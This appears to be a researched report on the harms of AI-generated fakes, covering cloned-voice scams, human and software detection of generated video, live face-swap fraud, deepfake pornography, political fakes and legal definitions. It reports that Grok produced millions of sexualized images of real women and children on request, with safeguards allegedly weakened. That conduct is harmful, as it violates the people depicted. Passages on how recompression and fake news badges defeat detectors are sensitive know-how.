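Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly 20% more than the year before, according to the FTC. In June 2026, the agency reported that nearly $1 billion of that went to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies. But these scams arrive by text, email and social media as well as by phone, and the totals don't separate scams that used cloned voices from those that didn't. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of scam messages about tolls, which involve no voice.

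The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives losses from AI-related scams for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The centre received 22,364 complaints about these scams, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall.

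| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

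Most AI-related losses came from investment scams, where AI may have written chat messages or produced a celebrity endorsement. The category closest to voice cloning is "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these, but the FBI doesn't make clear whether that includes calls without a cloned voice.

"AI related" means only that the complaint refers to AI. The count could include someone who lost money in a fake AI trading scheme, but it would miss a grandmother who never suspected that her grandson's voice was cloned. The FBI says that many victims don't realise how far AI may have been involved. The count could fall as clones improve, because fewer victims would recognise them. The data cover only one year, so they can't yet show a trend.

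The Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE published an investigation of scams in September 2026. The Associated Press' *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026) reports that the 58 victims interviewed had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million, and that only one had got any money back. FRONTLINE's *Most Scam Victims Get No Help and Some End Up Losing More* (2026) says in general terms that AI has given scammers new scale and sophistication. Its main case is a widower who lost $800,000 to "Emily", a woman he had met online. The reporters traced the money to a scam compound in Myanmar and recovered her fake profile and hundreds of pages of messages.

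FRONTLINE also cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost close to $200 billion to fraud in 2024. The FTC says victims reported a little over $12 billion that year, so about 94% of the estimated losses went unreported. With so much fraud unreported, a large change in voice-clone fraud could easily go unnoticed.

None of these figures separates cloned voices from ordinary impersonation. Better record-keeping would help at banks and large companies, which often record calls and could check disputed ones for synthetic speech. A call to someone's grandmother usually leaves no recording, so an investigator may have no way to find out whether the voice was cloned.

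## Video: recorded clips and live calls

A generated video can fail in all the ways a generated picture can, and in several more. People and objects have to move convincingly and obey physics, faces have to stay the same from frame to frame, and any sound has to match what happens on screen. ASMR videos, a popular genre of quiet close-ups in which someone slices, taps or brushes things, are a hard test of this. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sora 2 clip in which a tomato keeps its shape after a knife has gone through it, and another in which the knife cuts into a hand. Sora 2 also tended to add human voices where viewers would expect to hear slicing.

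Flaws in a generated video can be brief. *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* collected about 4,300 giveaways that people had noticed in 3,300 generated clips, and recorded where in the frame each one appeared and when it started and stopped. A viewer looking at another part of the screen may miss a brief flaw.

Mismatched sound may annoy viewers without making them suspicious. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), people liked a video less when its sound was out of sync with the picture, but they remained unsure whether it had been altered. Some people who watched the unaltered version thought it had been altered too.

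### Runway's Turing Reel

Runway's *The Turing Reel* (January 2026) tested whether 1,043 people could tell real video from clips made by Gen-4.5, the company's newest video generator at the time. Each person judged ten real and ten generated five-second clips, one at a time. For each generated clip, Runway gave the generator the first frame of a real stock video and kept the first result, so the test measured average output rather than hand-picked fakes.

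People got 57.1% of their answers right, with 56.1% for generated clips and 58.0% for real ones. That gives a d-prime of about 0.36, which means they could tell the two apart only slightly, but with nearly 21,000 answers the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Runway's headline result was that over 90% of people "could not reliably distinguish" Gen-4.5's clips from real video. Runway counted people as able to do so only if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, and 99 people (9.5%) did. With only 20 clips, someone who gets 70% right in the long run would still score below 15 on 58% of tries, so the other 90% probably includes many people with a modest ability to tell the difference.

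The 99 aren't necessarily skilled either. If everyone had the same 57.1% chance of judging each clip correctly, about 8% of them, or 83 people, would get 15 right by luck. The extra 16 are weak evidence that a minority of viewers is unusually good at this. The 90% figure makes Gen-4.5 seem more convincing than the underlying answers do. Runway sells the model and benefits from such a result.

### Why the subject of the clip matters

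Accuracy in Runway's test was 58% to 65% for clips of people, but only 45% to 47% for animals and architecture. Runway didn't test why, but there are likely reasons. Viewers have spent their lives watching faces and hands, so they notice small errors in them. A clip of someone picking up a cup can also go wrong if the hand touches the cup in the wrong place or the cup doesn't move with the hand. A slow shot of a building has no such contact, and few viewers know what that particular building looks like.

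A model can make a view of a building realistic enough to pass as real but fail with a person climbing the stairs inside. Some kinds of misuse therefore become practical before others. A fake clip of smoke over a city needs little more than realistic buildings and slow movement, while a fake clip of a named person throwing a punch needs a convincing likeness, realistic body movement and a believable impact.

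ASMR clips are among the harder videos for AI to generate. Wang and colleagues had ten people judge a mixture of real and generated ones, with sound where it was available. The participants were right 87.5% of the time on average, and 81% of the time for Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, the most convincing generator. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the AI models that judged such clips, was right 71% of the time.

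The human accuracy of 87.5% may overstate how well people detect fakes. Wang and colleagues also report an average human F1 score of 70%. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of clips flagged as fake that really are fake. If half the clips were fake, 87.5% accuracy would mean an F1 of at least about 86%. Either the numbers contain a mistake or one kind of clip was much more common than the other, in which case people could reach high accuracy by mostly giving the more common answer.

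People recognize some generated scenery as fake. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of nature, history and film scenes, half of them generated. Participants correctly identified at least three-quarters of one generator's nature clips, but also mistook about half of the real nature clips for generated ones. Part of the difficulty with landscapes may therefore be that real ones can look artificial.

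### Differences between generators

Sarfraz and colleagues compared ways of generating video. Viewers flagged 43% of the clips generated from a written description as AI-made, compared with 79% of those generated by animating a still picture. They also flagged 36% of the real clips, so they could barely tell the clips generated from descriptions apart from real footage.

However, the gap could come from the models rather than the method, because the written descriptions went to Google's Veo 3 and the stills went mainly to a Lightricks model. The comparison also used only six clips of each type, and designers had picked each clip as the best of several attempts.

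A newer study, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the model was at least part of the explanation. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. This time the hardest fakes to spot were animated stills from a later Lightricks model. Viewers flagged 25% of them as fake, compared with 24% of the real clips.

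These viewers called 25% of the Lightricks clips fake, compared with 24% of real clips, so the Lightricks clips were about as convincing as real footage, at least for five silent seconds that started from a real frame. Although guessing gives 50%, the 25% figure doesn't show that people were tricked into getting the answer backwards, because these viewers should call about 24% of even flawless fakes fake.

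The paper's full title says we "cannot tell fake from real anymore", which overstates the results for the other generators. Across all of them, viewers flagged 52.6% of the fakes, which is more than twice the rate for real clips and gives a d-prime of 0.77, although Shykula and colleagues call it near chance. Viewers flagged 77% of the clips from Grok Imagine and 48% of those from Veo 3.1. With roughly 100 to 130 answers per generator, each generator's figure could be off by about nine percentage points.

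A developer who relied on popularity ratings to track the risk of deception could be badly misled. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, rates video generators by asking people which of two clips they prefer. Among the seven generators in the study, Grok Imagine had the highest rating, but its clips were the easiest to spot. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, yet viewers spotted only 43% of the clips it made from written descriptions. People may prefer a glossy, dramatic look that seems out of place in a webcam video. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the commercial generators made no clips of official statements.

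### False footage of wars and disasters

People may act on a fake clip of a crisis before anyone checks it, as with the false photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and used nine generators to continue each scene. Twenty reviewers then judged the clips as real, generated or uncertain, with three reviewers per clip.

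They correctly labelled generated clips 60.3% of the time and wrongly labelled real ones as generated 22.8% of the time. Their accuracy on generated clips ranged from 76% for OmniWeaving to 41% for Seedance 2.0, with Kling at 45%.

| Test | Generated clips flagged | Real clips flagged | d-prime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips from written descriptions | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
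| Runway, mixed subjects | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| Shykula and colleagues, people speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Liang and colleagues, crises | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, animated stills | 79% | 36% | 1.16 |

Viewers caught about the same share of fakes in Runway's test as in the study of people speaking. But viewers in Runway's test also mistook far more real clips for fakes, so they were only about half as good at telling real clips from fakes.

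Averages understate what someone could do with a single good clip. Liang and colleagues sent the fakes that had fooled all three reviewers to two more people. Of the roughly 16,000 fakes in the study, 633 fooled all five. Kling and Seedance 2.0 each produced about 160 of these, or roughly 9% of their output, so a person might need about a dozen attempts to get one. Even a genuine clip, with a 71.9% chance of passing each reviewer, would pass all five only 19% of the time if reviewers judged independently.

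Having more people judge a video doesn't necessarily make fakes easier to detect. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, ten crowd workers judged each video. They rarely called a real video fake but missed many manipulated ones, and pooling their answers couldn't identify the fakes that most of them had missed.

Detection software did worse when the clips looked like social media posts. Liang and colleagues recompressed a sample of the crisis videos, halved their resolution, cut the frame rate and added a made-up news badge. Five detection setups, all based on AI models trained for the task, then caught an average of 1.4% of the fakes, down from 46%. Adding only the badge to the recompressed clips cut detection from 30% to 14%, although the badge didn't change the scene itself. The study tested these changes on software, so it doesn't show how much they would affect people.

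A forger can also alter just a small part of a real video. *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025) found that people were much worse at spotting small changes to real footage, such as a swapped face or a missing object, than wholly generated clips. The paper puts the drop at over 30% in one place and over 40% in another. The generators date from late 2024 and early 2025, and wholly generated video has improved since, so the gap may now be smaller.

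### Replacing a face during a call

Most of these generators are too slow for impersonating someone on a live video call. The open models that Shykula and colleagues ran took between 3 and 33 minutes to make a five-second clip on a powerful data-centre chip. Live impersonators usually use software that replaces only the caller's face, frame by frame, and may use another program to change the voice. The caller's movements, room and conversation are real, so the software has much less to generate. But at 30 frames a second, it must produce a new face every 33 milliseconds.

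In the best-known case, in January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with people who appeared to be colleagues, including the chief financial officer. The employee had been suspicious but put those doubts aside and sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). Arup confirmed that the criminals had used "fake voices and images". The employee discovered the fraud after checking with the head office in the UK.

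The public evidence doesn't establish that the criminals in the Arup case used live deepfakes, though people often cite the case as proof that they work. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported the police's account, in which everyone on the call except the employee was fake and the criminals had built their deepfakes from publicly available video and audio. The account doesn't mention software generating faces during the call, and recorded clips might have been enough if the employee mostly listened. The case does show that fake colleagues on a video call can help overcome a person's doubts.

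*Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a case closer to live impersonation, involving a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. Victims met a woman online, saw her AI-generated face on video calls, and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police said the ring took more than $46 million. The face had to look real, but it didn't have to match anyone the victims already knew.

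Stone notes that the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 warns of investment fraudsters who use "AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures" in both social media posts and video calls. The FBI's loss figures don't separate live video from recorded clips.

In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged fraud of about $129 million. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes it as a voice and video scheme, but *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) mainly describes phone calls. A fake chief executive would mention a confidential deal, and a fake lawyer would then supply the bank details. The three are presumed innocent, and at least one denies the charges.

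*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the group targeted thousands of companies. Three of the reported losses were close to $5 million each. If losses of that size were typical, the group succeeded about 26 times, a success rate of around 1% or less. Even at 1%, the group would have taken an average of $50,000 per company targeted, so it could profit even if nearly every attempt failed.

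The alleged scheme also depended on more than the quality of the fakes. The fake lawyer had a handwritten script that included an answer for anyone who asked whether colleagues had signed the same secrecy agreement. Brinsa recounts that an employee at a New York investment bank approved a payment, but the back office stopped it. The group had sought about $2.85 million there. The back office never saw or heard the caller, so a more convincing face or voice would have made no difference.

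### Response time and picture quality

Software takes time to replace a face, and the delay can be a clue that the face is fake. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 video sessions in which six volunteers followed short instructions on camera, such as turning their heads. Software replaced the volunteer's face in two-thirds of the sessions. Those sessions were slower for all six people, typically by about one second.

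Genuine and fake sessions overlapped a lot, though. In a random pair of one genuine and one fake session, the fake would be slower about 73% of the time. The researchers also left out sessions in which the person ran out of time, so the real difference may not be exactly one second. An identity-verification company could combine the delay with other evidence, but an employee on a call with the boss would probably assume the connection was slow.

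A poor connection helps an impostor on a video call, as it does on the phone, so a fraudster may have reason to prefer one. It hides the blurred edges and flicker around a replaced face, and the other person can blame it for slow replies or lips that don't match the words.

Timing checks will become less useful as the software that generates fake faces gets faster. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) modelled calls in which the fake face added a fixed delay. With a delay of 25 milliseconds, one timing check would rank a fake as slower than a genuine caller about 72% of the time, and the average of ten checks would do so 97% of the time. With no delay, any number of checks did no better than guessing. The model assumed that delays varied independently from one check to the next, which may make repeated checks look more effective than they would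 be in practice.

Live impersonation can also depend on whether the software is fast enough. A face that looks perfect but lags by two seconds may fail on a good connection, and faster software alone could make it succeed. As with cloned voices, hanging up and calling the person back on a known number is an effective defence however realistic the fake is.

### Whether people who are fooled share more

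In most video studies, viewers only judge whether a clip is real or fake. Xue and colleagues also asked participants how certain they were of each answer and how likely they were to share the clip in a chat with family or friends. Willingness to share was low, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Xue and colleagues measured excess certainty by subtracting accuracy from certainty. Someone who is 90% certain on average but right only 60% of the time has an excess of 30 percentage points. People whose excess was about 20 points higher scored about a third of a point higher on the seven-point scale of willingness to share, after allowing for differences such as age and AI use.

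People who were more overconfident in their judgments were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were generated. This may simply be because people act more readily on beliefs they are sure of.

The link between excess certainty and willingness to share doesn't establish that being fooled makes people share more. Excess certainty combines how sure people feel with how often they are wrong, so feeling sure could alone explain the link. Participants had also just judged whether the clip was real, which may have affected whether they wanted to share it. The study measured intentions, not actual sharing, and the clips showed everyday scenes such as people cooking, not disasters or requests for money.

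The results suggest that a viewer's confidence is a poor safeguard. The least accurate quarter of participants got 45% of their answers right and were 62% certain on average. The most accurate quarter got 82% right but were only slightly more certain, at 67%. Asking an employee if they are sure they saw the director would therefore reveal little about whether they did.

A better experiment would show people more and less realistic versions of the same false clip and record whether they shared it, sent money or contacted someone to check. It would also need to ask those who shared it what they believed at the time, because people sometimes pass on a clip they know is generated, to amuse their friends or humiliate the person in it.

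## Harm without deception, and doubt about genuine recordings

A forged receipt costs a firm money only if the expense clerk believes it, but a sexual image can humiliate a colleague even if nobody in the office takes it for a photograph. Waiting to address such images until fakes are convincing would therefore be too late. Convincing fakes also give people a reason to disbelieve real recordings.

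### Sexual images that fool nobody

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted videos on Reddit in autumn 2017 that put the faces of famous actresses on the bodies of pornographic performers. Other users asked for more and named the women they wanted to see, so they knew the videos were fake. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) cites a survey by the security firm DeepTrace in which 96% of online deepfakes were pornographic.

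Rini and Cohen call the wrong done to these women "virtual domination". Some users asked for videos of ex-girlfriends or acquaintances, which suggests that they wanted power over a particular woman and not just pornography. On this view, the man who makes the video wrongs her by turning her into something he can pose as he likes, whether or not anyone believes the video is real.

*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) gives deception more weight, but only as one of three considerations. The others are whether the person shown would object to the portrayal and what the maker intended. For de Ruiter, the most distinctive wrong is using someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would object to.

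Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that people have a legitimate interest in authority over how others use their image, and that a deepfake can violate this interest even if it causes no further harm. This offers an answer to the objection that a fake nobody believes is no worse than a private fantasy or a rude drawing, which may be unpleasant but doesn't usually injure anyone. Satire complicates the argument because politicians don't consent to caricatures either. Kirkpatrick separates acceptable uses of a person's image from wrongful simulation by an algorithm, but an AI-generated parody is a hard case for any such distinction.

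Sexualized deepfakes do substantial harm even when they look unrealistic, and more as they become realistic. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) lists damage to reputation, lost jobs and sextortion among their risks. An employer who knows an image is fake has less reason to dismiss the person in it, and a blackmailer's threat is stronger if the victim expects other people to believe the picture.

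Likeness probably matters more than realism when an image is crude, because even a clumsy image can humiliate a teenager if her classmates recognise her.

### What drove the surge of Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social media platform, X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask the account to alter it. In late December 2025, large numbers of them began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

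The account posted these pictures publicly, under its own name, in reply to the people who had asked for them. Anyone reading the thread could see that they were AI-generated, although copies posted elsewhere would lose that context. The women shown were still distressed, and one of them wrote, "Immediately delete this."

The Canadian commissioner's report and Conger and colleagues' article together give a timeline:

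| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March to April 2025 | Users can ask Grok's public account to generate images, and about a month later to edit them |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, keeps the original person's face more recognisable after editing |
| 23–24 December 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other users' pictures |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
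| 8 January 2026 | X limits image generation through the account to paying users, and xAI blocks more sexual requests |

Likeness improved about five months before the surge, and neither source reports a new image model in late December, so better quality can't easily explain a fourteenfold increase from one nine-day period to the next. The improvement may still have been necessary, since users might have lost interest in pictures that didn't look like their targets. Monthly counts from the summer would help show whether sexual requests rose after the July upgrade, but neither source gives any.

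The commissioner links the surge to the new button, which is plausible but doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. The button was available for about a week of the earlier, quieter period. It also sent users to Grok's separate website, whereas Conger and colleagues counted posts by the public account. Musk's post fits the timing better. It showed a huge audience what the account would do, and every public reply then showed more people.

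The decline also suggests that access and safeguards matter. The commissioner cites AI Forensics, a nonprofit that found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January. By 13–14 January, after the restrictions, the share had fallen to close to 10%, though the images had not become less realistic. Some users may have stopped because of the public outcry, so the restrictions may not account for the whole decline.

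The totals are less certain than the timing. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or just over three million, but it also counted images of men, children and people in swimwear. Neither figure shows how many of the people pictured had consented.

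The center's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children comes from finding 101 in a random sample of 20,000 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. This treats an estimate as a minimum and may also apply a narrower legal category to the center's broader count of sexualized images.

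The commissioner found that X and xAI had broken Canada's privacy law by not obtaining consent from the people shown. The law treats an image of an identifiable person as personal information even if what it depicts never happened. The companies replied that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool and offered it commercially.

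xAI had assessed the privacy risks beforehand. Its assessment considered photorealistic images that someone might use for blackmail or misinformation, and rated the occasional sexualized deepfake as a "low" risk. According to the commissioner, it did not consider that a large number of ordinary users might make them. xAI had foreseen a few bad actors with convincing fakes, and got a crowd that didn't need to convince anyone.

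The companies took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions. In June 2026, the commissioner acknowledged that they had since added several layers of safeguards, but said the companies hadn't shown that these worked. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the states accuse it of deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users. If the states prove this, it would strengthen the case that safeguards mattered more than quality.

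### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds this material and works to have it removed, reported in January 2026 that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos during 2025, up from 13 in 2024. They had found 1,286 in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the first half of 2024.

In its first large count, in 2023, the IWF found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated still images in a month. Analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. Of those, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

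The jump in the number of videos looks like a threshold effect, and realism was probably part of the cause. The IWF said in 2025 that the videos had become almost indistinguishable from real footage. These videos don't need to fool anyone, so if realism increased their number, that was probably because the people who make and collect them want realistic material.

The IWF also pointed to the growing choice of easily available video generators, so access improved at the same time as quality. The figures are counts of the videos analysts found, which depend on where and how long they looked. A few prolific offenders could also account for much of the increase, and these causes can't be separated using the counts alone.

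Realism adds a separate harm here. Investigators who can't tell whether a child in a video is real may spend time searching for someone who doesn't exist, which delays help for real children.

### Crude edits and false captions

Political fakes do depend on people believing them, but they can be made without AI. Rini and Cohen describe an edited 2016 video of Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta. Someone cut a single word from a speech, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran instead of his opponents' use of it. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. In the United States, an anti-abortion group released misleadingly edited recordings of a Planned Parenthood representative in 2015, and several states then cut the organisation's funding.

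In such cases, people could already get highly realistic material easily, without a generator. Nearly everything in an edited recording is real, including the face, the voice and the room. When real footage of an old war is given a false caption, the footage itself is entirely real. These cases are therefore not evidence that realism doesn't matter.

A better test is a fake that looks wrong, such as the deepfake of Donald Trump that a Belgian political party released in 2018. In it, he urged Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. His mouth was out of sync with the rest of his face, and at the end he said the video was fake. According to Rini and Cohen, some commenters still seemed to believe it. If the share of people deceived rises gradually with realism, a few people in a varied audience would believe even a poor fake. We also can't tell from a handful of comments how many people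 the video persuaded.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined the cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. Half of the cases, 39 out of 78, had no deceptive purpose. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found that cheap conventional fakes were used seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 election.

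Their argument concerns marginal risk, the harm that a new model adds beyond what existing tools allow. It is convincing for a national campaign making one video, because the campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars. It is weaker for someone who wants a thousand different videos, or who wants to smear a local school board candidate but wouldn't pay $300. The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it may be missing the best fakes.

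The review also predates the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Wu and colleagues list later cases, including AI-generated group portraits that falsely linked Zohran Mamdani and other public figures to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Reuters debunked in 2026. A skilled photo editor could have made those portraits but would have more trouble making a convincing minute of footage of a battle that never happened, so the cost comparison needs repeating for video.

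### Fakes that people know are fake

Labelling a fake is meant to stop it from deceiving people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three online experiments with several hundred people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, then judged whether the person was guilty. Some had first received a warning that the video was fake.

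Warnings reduced the video's influence, but many participants still relied on the confession, including some who said they believed the warning. Psychologists have found that written misinformation can also keep influencing people's reasoning after they accept a correction.

The result weakens the case for policies that depend on labels, but it doesn't show that realism is irrelevant. The confessions were realistic deepfakes, and cruder ones might have influenced participants less. Participants were also judging a stranger they knew little else about, while a juror or voter would usually have other evidence.

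A fake can also hurt its target when the audience doesn't believe it. Rini and Cohen use the term "illocutionary harm" for wrongly pressuring someone into saying something they would rather not say. They cite a legend, almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread an absurd sexual rumour about an opponent just to make him deny it. A deepfake of the rumoured act could force a politician to hold a press conference about it, even if most people laughed at it and didn't believe it.

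Rini and Cohen think this harm is distinct from embarrassment or a damaged reputation because it abuses the victim as a speaker, much as a forced confession does. Critics might reply that distress and damage to reputation account for all the harm that matters. On either view, the politician has to issue the denial, and realism probably makes this more common, since journalists are more likely to ask about a video that might be genuine.

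### When a recording proves less

Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that convincing fakes harm even people who never believe one. A recording carries information about an event because it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. As convincing fakes become more common, that difference shrinks, and viewers can learn less from genuine recordings.

Suppose that, before seeing any recording, a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a mayor took a bribe. If the mayor did, there is a 30% chance that a recording of it comes out. If the mayor didn't, there is some smaller chance, f, that a convincing fake comes out instead. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a bribe once the voter has seen a recording:

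P(bribe, given a recording) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × f)

| Chance of a convincing fake if there was no bribe (f) | How many times likelier a recording is if the bribe happened | Probability of a bribe, given a recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 300 | 97% |
| 3% | 10 | 53% |
| 10% | 3 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the recording has no value as evidence, and the voter's estimate is back to the original 10%. In the third row, a careful voter would rightly doubt the recording, but if the mayor really did take the bribe, that voter has lost the chance to find out.

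The value of f depends on how realistic fakes can be, how many people want to frame the mayor, and how easily they can try. If people could make perfect fakes but nobody did, the recording would keep almost all of its value as evidence.

*Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* argues that deepfakes needn't destroy public knowledge. Photographic trickery is old, and people already had to judge written reports and pictures critically before photography existed. They can treat recordings the same way.

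The example partly supports this. Suppose f is 10%, but a newspaper investigates each recording before publishing it and rejects 99% of the fakes and none of the genuine ones. The chance that a fake reaches the voter falls to 0.1%, which restores the 97%. But this helps only people whose recordings a trusted newspaper will investigate. A tenant who films a landlord's threats on a phone may have nobody to vouch for the video.

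Listening tests by Lavan and colleagues suggest that better fakes make people doubt real recordings, since listeners trusted the same human voices less when they heard them among good clones.

### The liar's dividend

A viewer can't know the true value of f and has to guess. If convincing fakes are rare but the viewer thinks they are common, the viewer might have only 25% confidence in a recording that deserves 97%. This harm depends on what people believe AI can do, so it can begin before AI can make convincing fakes.

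In *Deep Fakes*, an influential law article, Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a dishonest person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They also noticed that educating the public about deepfakes has the unpleasant side effect of making this excuse more believable.

Gabon had an early case of this kind of doubt. President Ali Bongo had been ill and out of sight for weeks when he appeared in a video address at the end of 2018, and critics suggested it was a deepfake. Later forensic tests found no sign of manipulation. Soldiers attempted a coup a week after the address and said the address had increased their doubts about his fitness to govern. It isn't clear that the rumour influenced them. The rumour spread years before anyone could buy a convincing video generator.

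In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a California court that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance software might be deepfakes. The judge was unconvinced and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath. Courts, unlike voters, can compel a speaker to say whether a recording is genuine.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the excuse works on voters. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. In some, the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Some suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, and others urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

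Both approaches raised support for the politician more than staying silent or apologising did when people had read about the scandal. They were largely ineffective when people had seen video of it. The false claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

That is good evidence that a liar's dividend exists for written reports, which need no AI. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments predate the much better video generators of 2025. If people now suspect that any video could be fake, the same denial might work against video too. Repeating the video experiments every year or two would show whether such denials are becoming more effective.

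Records of AI incidents are unlikely to show a gradual loss of trust in genuine recordings. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported cases and found that most harmed someone other than the user. But they point out that incident databases record single events, so they are likely to miss harms that build up over time.

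### How laws define a convincing fake

Lawmakers have to decide how realistic a fake must be before a rule applies to it. Three current legal texts set different thresholds.

| Law | Operative words | Examples of what it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" | Sexual images that are obviously artificial |
| EU AI Act's definition of a deep fake | "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" | Sexual images that fool nobody, and real footage with a false caption |
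| EU ban on nudification systems | "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" | Cartoonish images, and realistic ones in swimwear |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images of a person without consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. For AI-generated images, the test is roughly whether a reasonable person viewing the image as a whole would be unable to tell it from a real one. Far less realistic images can also humiliate the person they depict.

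The Act sets no threshold for how often people must fail to spot a fake before it counts as indistinguishable. A defendant might also argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label makes an image distinguishable, even though the label does little to protect the person shown. Most of the bikini pictures that Grok produced would fall outside the Act because it covers only nudity and sexual conduct.

The AI Act's definition is broader, but its main consequence is a duty to disclose that the content is artificial, which is a sensible response to deception but almost useless against virtual domination. The duty falls on "deployers", which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate.

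The European Union added the nudification ban to the AI Act in 2026. It has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. The ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, when the person has not explicitly consented.

"Realistic" is a less demanding standard here than "indistinguishable" is in the American law. Under the recitals, which explain how to read the ban, the face, voice or body must appear "in a credible real-life manner". The setting can be absurd, and the body needn't match the person's real one. Viewers don't have to believe the image, so a label wouldn't exempt it. This standard fits the philosophers' argument much better than a test of deception does.

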